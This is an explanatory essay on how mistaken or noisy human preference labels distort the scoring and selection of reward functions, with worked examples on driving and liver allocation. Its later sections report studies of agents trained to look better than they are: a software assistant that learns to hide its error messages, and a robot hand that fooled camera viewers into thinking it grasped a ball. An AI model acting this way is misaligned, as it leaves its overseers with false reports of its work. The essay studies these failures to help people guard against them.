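A person may understand both options, think carefully and still have no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, and in Wang's view, he could have known exactly what each would achieve and still had no preference. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

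A small improvement can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. If A and B are equally good, a slightly better version of A (A+) must be better than B. If the person still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war effort would probably not have settled the student's choice.

Such choices also arise when people design automated decision rules; one of Wang's examples is allocating donated livers. If hospitals share organs over a wider area, the sickest patients have a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys increase costs and the risk to the organ. Suppose policy A prevents more deaths and policy B treats regions more equally, and a health official finds them incommensurable. Policy A+ prevents one more death than A and is otherwise identical. She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference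 between A and B or between A+ and B.

A reward function cannot reproduce this pattern, because it gives each policy a number. If A and B have the same number, A+ ranks above B. If they have different numbers, one ranks above the other. If the official labels both undecided pairs as equal, a reward function can match her preference for A+ over A and at most one of the two ties. In the TAC formula, P is then 1, Q and X₀ are 0 and Y₀ is 1, so the highest possible score is 1 / √(1 × 2), or about 0.71.

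If the form doesn't allow ties, the official has to pick a winner in all three pairs. Suppose she picks A over B and A+ over B. A reward function that ranks the policies A+, A, B would then score a perfect 1 instead of 0.71. The designer would see a higher score because two of the three labels record preferences that the official doesn't have.

A minority of philosophers hold that in a hard choice, one option is better or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. On this view, the forced labels are guesses about a real preference, and some may be wrong. Wang rejects this view and argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a new preference. An arbitrary pick may be fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but the official should have time to deliberate before labeling a liver-allocation policy.

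## How can a settled preference rest on a false belief?

A health official can deliberate carefully about how to allocate livers and still label the wrong policy as better. Suppose she wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and believes that sharing organs over a wider area will do this. If the longer journeys damage so many livers that more patients die, she has favoured a policy she would reject if she knew the facts. Her preference is still settled, because she would give the same label next week or if the question were worded differently.

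A label depends on both what a person values and what she believes will happen. The official is sincere, but her error is systematic because the same false belief affects every comparison between wide and narrow sharing.

### False beliefs about the agent

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. A labeller who watches a clip of each may reasonably prefer the short road if she thinks the car will become an expert driver. If it turns out to be a mediocre one, her label will have taught it to take the cliff road, where a small mistake is fatal. If she instead underestimates the car and prefers the longer road, it will learn to make a needless detour.

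Such clips are segments, meaning pieces of a trajectory that may stop before the task is over, so the labeller has to imagine the rest. To learn a reward function from her labels, researchers need a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a person will choose one segment over another. Dandekar and colleagues discuss three models. Each gives a segment a score S and then uses the same formula:

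P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S(A) − S(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The larger the constant α, the more reliably the person picks the segment with the higher score. The models differ only in S:

- Partial return: S = Σ γᵗ r(t), the discounted sum of the rewards in the segment.
- Regret: S = Σ γᵗ A*(s, a), the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards.
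- Belief-based: S = Σ γᵗ Aᵇ(s, a), the same sum, if the agent afterwards follows the policy b that the labeller expects of it.

The advantage of taking action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), and Dandekar and colleagues replaced the model's perfect agent with an imagined one.

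Suppose a safe move ends a game with 0 points, while a risky move earns nothing at once but leads to a position where the agent can win or lose 10 points. The labeller sees only the opening moves. Ignoring discounting, both moves have a partial return of 0, so the partial-return model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either. Under the regret model, the risky move scores 10 points more than the safe one because a perfect agent always wins. If the labeller expects the agent to win nine times in ten, the difference is 8 points under the belief-based model, and she will tend to choose the risky move. But if the trained agent wins only four times in ten, the risky move is worth −2 points on average, and she should have chosen the safe one.

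Assuming that the agent will be perfect is therefore not always best. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads people to give labels that produce the best policy training can achieve from the given pairs. Assuming perfect behaviour is ideal when labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, but it may not be when labels are few or the agent is limited. Nobody can compute this ideal in practice, and they use it only as a reference point.

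They then prove a limit on how much a false belief can cost. Suppose the labeller's estimate of Q for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. If J is the expected return of the trained policy, then

J(false belief) ≥ J(ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ).

The false belief can change the agent's choice only in that state, and only to an action that was within δ of the best one. The agent therefore loses at most δ per visit, and discounted visits add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the agent could lose up to 200 points from a belief that is wrong by 2. This worst case requires the agent to be in the misjudged state all the time. A tighter version of the bound limits the loss to 2 points if the state accounts for 1% of the discounted visits.

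The proof assumes that each label applies to a single step and contains no random error, and that the agent stores a separate choice for every state and obeys every label. When the labeller has several false beliefs, the paper puts the largest δ into the same formula. This underestimates the possible loss if two of the beliefs concern the same state. If she underrates the best action by 5 and overrates another by 5, the agent can lose almost 10 on each visit to that state. In agents that use neural networks, a false belief about one state can also change behaviour in others, which the proof doesn't cover.

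### Does the correct belief produce the best agent?

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of seven by seven squares, with a reward of 200 for the goal and −200 for falling off a cliff. The agent moved at random with a fixed probability, which stood in for any limit on its ability. A simulated labeller knew the rewards but could be wrong about this probability. The researchers generated her labels with the belief-based model, trained agents on them and recorded the average return:

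| Randomness the labeller assumes | Agent: 0 | Agent: 0.1 | Agent: 0.3 | Agent: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. A labeller who assumed perfect control taught the clumsier agents to walk beside the cliffs, where they often fell. But for the agent with a randomness of 0.1, the belief in a perfect agent did better than the correct belief. Averaged over all four agents, a labeller who always assumed perfect control did slightly better than one who was always right (−0.37 against −0.42). Larger mistakes in the belief didn't always lead to worse results. A false belief can make an agent worse, especially when the labeller underestimates a capable agent, but a more accurate belief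 doesn't always produce a better one.

### Can a short video change people's preferences?

Real labellers would make this kind of error only if their beliefs about the agent affected their labels. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge clips of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another first watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no video beforehand.

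Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In one clip, the car saved time with a manoeuvre that could be dangerous if it made a mistake, such as overtaking a slow car on a single-lane road. In the other, it drove more cautiously, for example by staying behind the slow car.

After attention checks, the researchers kept 146 participants, then randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers about which that person was extremely confident. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, was 0.31. This means that if one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the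 chance that the one who saw the crashes prefers more cautious driving is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other does. The researchers call this a small effect.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the competent-car video). The study shows that two opposite videos can separate people's preferences, but not that either video alone moves people away from their usual judgement. The confidence filter is another weakness, because if the videos also changed how confident people felt, the filter could have changed which answers remained in each group.

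The crash video might also have made people think about road danger in general instead of the car's ability. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn, then gave the replies to the language model GPT-4 to rate how safe the car seemed. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crashes, so the video probably changed beliefs about the car. The researchers didn't train an agent on these labels, so the study can't show which group's preferences would have produced the better driver.

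The result matters for TAC because designers may take trajectories from partly trained agents, as Muslimani and colleagues did. A stakeholder who sees several clumsy failures early may judge later clips more cautiously than one who sees the same clips in a different order.

### False beliefs about how the world works

A labeller can judge the agent's skill correctly and still misunderstand its surroundings. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point for every step. In one segment, the robot loses 1 point and ends at the left edge of the grid. In the other, it loses 2 points and moves towards the treasure on the right. Two people who both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly can prefer different segments. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer segment, while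 someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer the shorter one.

Suppose the grid does not wrap around, but the labeller thinks it does. A learning program that uses the regret model with the correct map treats her choice as if she knew the map too. It can then fit her choice only by inferring a large reward on the left, even though the choice came from her false belief.

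Marklund and Van Roy propose to score segments by their bootstrapped return instead:

S = Σ r(t) + V(last state)

Here V is the labeller's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The program learns r and V together from her choices. If two segments end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels, so her choice depends only on r. The program can then infer V from comparisons between segments with different endings. In the treasure example, it learns that each step subtracts 1 point and that she expects high reward from the left edge. It can keep the reward function, discard her estimate and plan with the correct map.

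The method's guarantee assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over entire futures, and that she prefers a segment exactly when she would prefer the whole future she imagines after it. She must also imagine a world where the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. Taken literally, this excludes someone who thinks that one crash would put the car out of action forever, although the method handles some exceptions by adding fictitious states to the model.

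The researchers tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought that the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward function for both people from their choices between three-step segments. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed all pairs of segments that ended in the same state, because those pairs made learning faster. The program then needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a very large number of choices for a grid of 25 squares, and the simulated people followed the assumed model exactly.

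Real people may not judge a move by what they see happen. If the robot pushes against the left wall and stays where it is, a labeller who judges what she sees will notice that it wasted a step, but one who judges the decision by what she thinks it should achieve may give it full credit because she believes the move leads to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people choose in this second way and misunderstand the environment, none of the models they compare will reliably recover the goal. Their method can separate goals from false beliefs about what comes after a segment, but not from false beliefs that distort how the person judges the segment itself.

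### How can an agent look better than it is?

Marklund and Van Roy assume that the labeller sees everything relevant in the segment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when she doesn't. Its example is a software assistant that installs programs and can hide its error messages. If the labeller sees no error, she can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or tried to install something, failed and hid the message.

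Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, an untouched computer 0 and a failed installation −10. The user always sees a confirmation when an installation succeeds. When the log is silent, she believes there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values a silent log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The assistant succeeds in 40% of its attempts:

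| Behaviour | True expected return | Return as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | −1 |
| Try, and show any errors | −2 | −2 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −2 | 3.4 |

Training on the user's preferences will favour trying and hiding the errors, because that looks best to the user, even though the best behaviour is to leave the computer alone. The program doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour produces the log the user prefers.

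Lang and colleagues represent the user's belief as B, the probability she assigns to each possible course of events after seeing an observation. She compares expected returns under B. If each course of events always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns how good behaviour looks to her rather than how good it is. The overestimation error is how much better behaviour looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks. In the example, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 9, and an untouched computer has an underestimation error of 1.

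Training rewards an agent for making a person overestimate its return more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for behaviour that appears to earn more than it does, and overjustification for behaviour that lowers the true return to make a good impression. For example, the assistant might leave the computer alone but print a long report to prove it. If having to read the report takes half a point off the user's return, the true return falls from 0 to −0.5, while the apparent return rises from −1 to −0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the person but is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

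The user's belief might have been accurate at first, if the untrained assistant rarely hid errors, but it becomes outdated as training changes the assistant. If she knew the assistant now always tried and always hid its failures, she would value a silent log at −10, and hiding errors would no longer help. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears if the person knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, but they call this case unrealistic.

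Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes won approval from people watching on video by only moving between the camera and the ball. The viewers wanted the hand to hold the ball and mistakenly thought that it did.

Lang and Forré propose attributing a person's approval to the behaviour she believed she saw. If the program is given her belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that grasping is good, even though the hand never grasped the ball. Lang and Forré describe a trajectory by features such as "ball grasped", and assume its true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value to the person. Her feedback follows the same formula, with the strengths she believes are present in place of the true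 ones. Someone who knows those beliefs can infer her values from her feedback.

Sometimes the feedback fits more than one reward function. If a person always believes that a grasped ball has also been lifted, we can infer from her feedback how much she values the two together, but not how much she values each alone. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the clips vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the features people use. They suggest that large AI models could help represent these beliefs, but they have not tested this.

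### Asking for truth and choosing errors

People who judge a language model's answers often can't tell whether a claim is correct. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, and 49% asked for it.

The researchers also checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Most dealt with advice, feelings or opinions, but 12 contained factual claims by the model, and nine of these had at least one error. Many errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

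Two cases are too few to show how common this is. The paper doesn't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness, and the users may have preferred the answers for other reasons, such as style. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that such choices could make a model less truthful without anyone intending it. This is plausible but goes beyond what they measured.

Other conversations show how much a person's judgement of an answer depends on what they know. An expert on Italian comics tested the model until it made something up. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. That user may have valued truth as much as anyone else, but because of a false belief, they would still favour false answers when labelling.

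### When the designer misreads a correct label

A label can also mislead when the person's values and beliefs are both correct. Knox's 2022 paper on the regret model gives the example of two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The reward function penalises the scrape, so the first clip has the higher partial return (summed reward). Most people would still prefer the second. A designer who assumes people rank clips by partial return would conclude from their labels that they don't mind crashes.

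Knox and colleagues studied how people judge segments by teaching participants a delivery game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the rules. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial-return model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while pure guessing scores 0.69. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual answer, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but people clearly considered more than the rewards within a segment.

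This problem disappears for many TAC scores. If actions have predictable results, an action's advantage equals its reward plus γV(next state) − V(current state). The terms added to the reward are the ones used in potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. They cancel in the total except for the values of the first and last states. The first value is the same for all trajectories that begin in the same state, and the last is 0 if they run until the task ends. As Knox and colleagues note, regret and partial return then predict the same preferences. The labeller's belief about the agent cancels out of the belief-based model in the same way.

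The problem can return even with whole trajectories, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose one car runs a red light and arrives safely, while another stops at the light and is hit by a falling branch. A stakeholder who judges the driving decisions will prefer the second drive. A reward function that gives the safe arrival a higher return will not match her label, which lowers its TAC, even though it may express her goals perfectly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface.

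The designer can avoid this by asking the stakeholder to compare probability distributions, like the gamble in the first section, instead of single drives. For example, the stakeholder could compare all the drives of a car that runs red lights with all the drives of a car that stops.

Recordings that stop early are harder to deal with. An industrial plant may run for years, so any recording ends while rewards are still to come. An operator may prefer an hour of low output that leaves the machines in good condition to an hour of high output that leaves them close to failure. If the designer computes the return only for that hour, a reward function that ignores the damage will score higher on TAC.

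## What do wrong preferences do to the score and to the choice of reward?

We can calculate how wrong labels affect TAC once we assume how the errors arise. A reward function's "true score" is the TAC it would get if every label were correct.

### Random errors lower the score

Suppose the stakeholder labels N pairs, there are no ties, and each label is independently wrong with probability e. TAC is then (P − Q) / N, so each match adds 1/N and each mismatch subtracts 1/N.

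If the reward function orders a pair correctly, the label agrees with it with probability 1 − e and contradicts it with probability e. On average, the pair then adds (1 − 2e)/N instead of 1/N. If the reward function gets the pair wrong, the pair subtracts (1 − 2e)/N on average instead of 1/N. Every contribution shrinks by the same factor, so

expected TAC = (1 − 2e) × true score.

If one label in five is wrong, a flawless reward function scores 0.6 on average, and one with a true score of 0.5 scores 0.3. The better function has the higher expected score as long as the error rate e is below one half. At one half, the labels are random and every function has an expected score of 0. Above one half, the order reverses.

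The formula also holds with ties if errors only reverse strict preferences. Such an error moves a pair between P and Q, or leaves it in the same group if the pair ties under the reward function, so the denominator of TAC doesn't change.

Error rates are hard to measure, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* provides data for a rough estimate. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of computer-driven races and agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they all had the same true preferences and made independent errors at the same rate e, this would happen with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 78.5% then implies an error rate of about 12%, and a flawless reward function would score about 0.76. The real error rate could be lower, because some disagreements may reflect different tastes, or higher, because people who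 share a false belief agree on the same wrong answer.

The error rate probably also varies between pairs, since a person may easily tell two very different trajectories apart but struggle with two similar ones. Muslimani and colleagues allow for this in their 2026 paper. Each pair then has its own factor, 1 − 2e, and the labels on difficult pairs have little influence on the expected score.

Unequal error rates can reverse the expected order of two flawed candidates even if every error rate is below one half. Suppose candidate A correctly ranks two difficult pairs with error rates of 45%, candidate B correctly ranks one easy pair with an error rate of 5%, and they agree on everything else. A has the higher true score, but its two pairs have factors of 0.1 each, while B's pair has a factor of 0.9, so B has the higher expected TAC. A flawless reward function would still have the highest expected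 score, because every factor is positive.

### Chance can reverse a choice

A designer has only one set of labels, so the better candidate can lose even when its expected score is higher. Pairs that both candidates order the same way raise or lower their scores together, so only the pairs they order differently can affect the choice.

The difference between two scores may come from very few pairs. The first section compared scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With 20 pairs and no ties, 0.9 means 19 matches and 0.6 means 16, so the whole difference can come from three pairs.

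Suppose two candidates disagree on three pairs and the better one is right about all of them. It loses if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

This probability is 0.104 when e is 0.2 and 0.216 when e is 0.3. If the better candidate is right about only two of the three pairs, the probabilities rise to 0.296 and 0.384.

The same method works for larger numbers of pairs. This table shows how often the better candidate loses if it is right about every pair on which the two disagree:

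| Pairs on which the candidates disagree | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.216 | 0.352 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.267 |
| 15 | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.213 |

The designer has to reason in the other direction, from the labels to which candidate is better. Suppose the labels favour the first candidate on all three pairs, each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the designer knows nothing else about these pairs. The probability that the second candidate is right about at least two of them is then 0.104. So even with a lead of 0.9 to 0.6 on 20 labels, there is about a one in ten chance that the lower-scoring candidate is better on these pairs. That risk may be acceptable for a toy problem, but probably not for a car.

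More labels help if they include more pairs that the candidate reward functions rank differently. For example, a hundred extra comparisons between a safe arrival and a crash will not distinguish two reward functions that both penalise crashes heavily.

The errors also have to be independent, which is unlikely if the stakeholder ranks clips instead of judging pairs separately. If she mistakenly puts the best of twelve clips last, 11 of the 66 labels are wrong, and the score of a flawless reward function falls from 1 to 0.67. If every pair has the same error rate, the expected score still follows the formula, but individual scores vary more than they would with independent labels.

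### Systematic errors favour the wrong reward function

Now suppose that a share b of the labels is wrong because of one false belief. A reward function that reproduces all the labels, including the wrong ones, scores 1. The true reward function orders every pair as the stakeholder would if she knew the facts. It matches a share 1 − b of the labels and contradicts a share b, so it scores

(1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b.

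If 10% of the labels are wrong, the true reward function scores 0.8. It scores lower than a wrong function that disagrees with it only on the mislabelled pairs, because every label on those pairs supports the wrong function. This happens even if only one pair is mislabelled.

A flawed reward function scores higher than the true one whenever the stakeholder also mislabelled more than half of the pairs it gets wrong, even if it doesn't reproduce all her errors. Suppose she mislabels 10 pairs out of 100, and a reward function gets nine pairs wrong, six of which are among her ten. It contradicts her labels on seven pairs, the three that only it gets wrong and the four that only she gets wrong, so it scores 0.86. The true reward function contradicts all ten of her wrong labels and scores 0.80.

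Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this result more certain. If 10% of comparisons in the wider population lead to the error, the true reward function will score between about 0.68 and 0.92 in 95% of samples of 100 labels. With samples of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.79 to 0.81. The function that reproduces the errors scores 1 in every sample. A designer who treats the spread between samples as the only uncertainty will become more confident in the wrong choice as she collects more data.

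Asking a stakeholder the same question several times has a similar effect. If she is wrong about a pair 20% of the time, and her answers are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if a false belief makes her wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong about 94% of the time.

### A false belief about crashes

In the driving example from the first section, a single belief can reverse a choice. Suppose the stakeholder agrees that a successful drive is worth 10 and staying parked 0, but thinks a crash should count as −100 instead of −50. She also wrongly believes that the gamble ends in a crash only 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

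| Option | Return with a crash at −50 | Return with a crash at −100 | Return the stakeholder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble | 4 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −100 | −100 |

By her own values, the gamble is worth −1, so the car should stay parked. But she thinks the gamble is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so she labels it as better. Her other five labels are correct.

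The reward function with −50 matches all six labels and scores 1. The one with −100, which expresses her own values, contradicts her label on the gamble and scores 0.67. If she had known the real crash rate, the scores would have been reversed.

The two functions favor driving up to different levels of crash risk. With a crash at −50, driving beats parking up to a crash risk of 1/6 (see the first section). With a crash at −100, driving at a crash risk of p is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a crash risk of 16%, driving is worth 0.4 points under the first function, so the car would drive, even though the drive is worth −7.6 points by the stakeholder's values.

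A much smaller misjudgement would have produced the same labels. If she had believed that the gamble crashed 9% of the time instead of 10%, she would have valued it at 0.1 and still labelled it as better than parking. The label doesn't show whether she was wrong by one percentage point or by nine.

These six labels leave the crash value uncertain, because any value between −90 and 0 scores 1. The designer could try to narrow the range by asking the stakeholder to compare parking with gambles that have other crash rates. But suppose the stakeholder thinks every crash rate is a tenth of what it really is. She will accept a gamble that crashes 90% of the time, because she thinks it crashes 9% of the time, and reject one that crashes 91% of the time. These two labels narrow the range to between about −1.11 and −0.99, although the stakeholder's true value is −100.

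A stakeholder would be unlikely to keep such an extreme belief after watching the car, but a milder error still distorts the result considerably. If she thought every crash rate was half what it really is, the designer would arrive at a crash value of about −45 after enough comparisons.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The comparisons so far involved two or three reward functions. If a designer tries dozens and keeps the one with the highest score, luck has probably raised that score.

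*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. In one example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

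The effect becomes smaller as the options move further apart, because the best option then wins on merit more often. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which Smith and Winkler fixed a simulation error that had made the expected disappointment look too small:

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
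|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Random label errors move a designer to a higher row of this table. With an error rate of 0.2, the expected score gaps between reward functions shrink to 60% of their true size. If the random variation in the scores stays the same, candidates that were 2 standard deviations apart are then 1.2 apart. The chance of choosing the best one falls from 92% to 78%, and the expected disappointment more than doubles.

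The selected reward function can score well even when no candidate has any merit. If 40 reward functions each order 15 independent pairs by tossing a coin, each function matches 7.5 labels on average, for an expected score of 0. The best of the 40 matches about 11.6 on average, for an average score of 0.54, and it scores at least 0.6 in about half of such trials. This happens even if every label is correct.

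The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and pairs. The best candidate scores about 0.39 on average with ten candidates and 15 pairs, and about 0.18 with 40 candidates and 150 pairs.

The numbers 40 and 15 are close to the 44 adjustments and 15 labelled pairs in the Lunar Lander study, but the study differed from this calculation. Participants adjusted earlier attempts, so their candidates were similar to one another and there were fewer independent chances of a high score by luck. Most of their reward functions were also better than a coin toss, and the pairs may have shared clips.

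On the other hand, participants could see which pairs their function got wrong and change the weights to fix them. Adjusting weights this way can fit accidental patterns faster than random guessing. A reward function with eight weights is also quite flexible. If the features vary freely between clips, a counting theorem by Thomas Cover implies that for about 60% of all possible sets of 15 labels, some choice of the eight weights reproduces every label. The real share may be lower in Lunar Lander, where the features don't vary freely. For example, a clip either ends in a crash or doesn't. Still, a patient designer might reach a very high score on 15 labels that carry little information.

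The final scores Muslimani and colleagues published for this study are probably less inflated. With 15 pairs and no ties, TAC can only be an odd multiple of 1/15, such as 0.60 or 0.73. The paper reports scores such as 0.61 and 0.68, which fit a calculation on all 148 labels. If so, participants had not seen the clips behind about 90% of the labels. Luck could still have affected the scores if the TAC participants used while tuning was also based on all 148.

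Researchers who use data to choose medical treatments or business policies face the same problem and usually call it the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that a model's predictions of how well a chosen policy will perform can show gains that don't exist, even when the model is accurate and the data come from a randomised trial. Training the evaluation model on separate data doesn't always prevent this. A designer can avoid this particular difficulty by comparing the chosen reward function directly with new labels, rather than with a model's predictions of them.

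Correcting an inflated score doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about methods that correct a policy's estimated value after selection. If the selected policy is ineffective, these methods reveal that but don't find a better one.

### What a high score can support

A designer who reports a TAC of 0.9 for a reward function may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the function agrees with the labels she collected, that it will agree with the stakeholder's future labels, or that it agrees with the stakeholder's informed preferences.

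If there are no ties, a TAC of 0.9 means that the reward function matches 95% of the collected labels. This follows from the formula, so it is true however many candidate reward functions the designer tried and however poor the labels are.

How well a reward's score predicts agreement with future labels depends on whether the collected pairs resemble future ones and on how much choosing the reward for its high score inflated that score. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested TAC on preferences from a vision-language model. TAC predicted the model's preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 labels or more. This result may be slightly too favourable, because the 400 test preferences included those used to calculate TAC.

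The test also shows why a reward function that predicts future labels well may not match what people want. The vision-language model agreed with human players on 74% of comparisons, so a reward function could predict the model's choices well and still repeat its mistakes.

A high average score on many new labels gives some information about their quality. No reward function can predict random errors, so if each label has probability e of being wrong at random, the expected score can't exceed 1 − 2e. An average of 0.9 implies a random error rate of at most about 5%. Systematic errors don't lower the maximum score, because a reward function can learn to reproduce them.

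Checking whether a reward function agrees with informed preferences therefore requires evidence about whether the labels are correct. In the driving example, the reward function with −50 would keep matching the stakeholder's label on the gamble as long as she believed the car crashed 1% of the time. New labels from her would not expose the mistake, but a record of how often the car actually crashed could.

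## What happens when the wrongly chosen reward is used for training?

The wrong reward function sometimes does no harm. In the crash example, the stakeholder's false belief led the designer to value a crash at −50 instead of −100. With −50, the car drives whenever the crash risk is below 17%. With −100, it drives only when the risk is below 9%. If every trip the car faces has a crash risk below 9% or above 17%, both functions lead to the same decisions.

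It is hard to know before training whether an error in the reward function will matter. TAC compares behaviours in clips the designer already collected, but a training algorithm tries new behaviour and reinforces whatever earns more reward. If the reward function gives too much reward to a behaviour that no clip showed, the agent may learn to do it all the time.

### Low error and high regret

Regret measures the loss from training on a mistaken reward function. It is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the trained policy, both calculated with the true reward function. If regret is zero, the agent does as well as possible, even if its reward function contains errors.

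Suppose a car can drive normally (worth 10), stay parked (0) or take a shortcut through a crowd of pedestrians (−50). The designer's data consist of 60% normal drives, 39.9% parked cars and 0.1% shortcuts. The table compares three reward functions, each with one wrong value. The average error weights each behaviour by its share of the data, and TAC uses all three pairs of behaviours.

| Wrong value | Average error | TAC | What the agent learns | Regret |
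|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut worth 9 | 0.059 | 0.33 | Drive normally | 0 |
| Shortcut worth 11 | 0.061 | −0.33 | Take the shortcut | 60 |
| Parking worth −20 | 7.98 | 1.00 | Drive normally | 0 |

Valuing the shortcut at 11 instead of 9 hardly changes the average error but raises the regret from 0 to 60. The function with by far the largest average error is harmless, because parking still ranks below a normal drive.

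The average error is low in the disastrous case only because shortcuts are rare in the data. If shortcuts made up half of the clips, the average error would be about 30, and the designer would probably notice. If they made up one clip in 10,000, the average error would fall to 0.006, but the regret would still be 60. Making shortcuts rarer can therefore make the average error as small as we like without reducing the regret.

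TAC handles this example better than the average error does, but only if the stakeholder compares the shortcut with another clip. If the clips show only normal drives and parked cars, all three functions have a TAC of 1.

### How far training moves from the data

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit on how far a policy's expected reward under a learned reward function can be from its true value:

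gap ≤ C × (root-mean-square reward error on the data).

The coverage factor C measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the data. Each behaviour contributes the square of its share of what the agent does, divided by its share of the data, and C is the square root of the total. C is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical.

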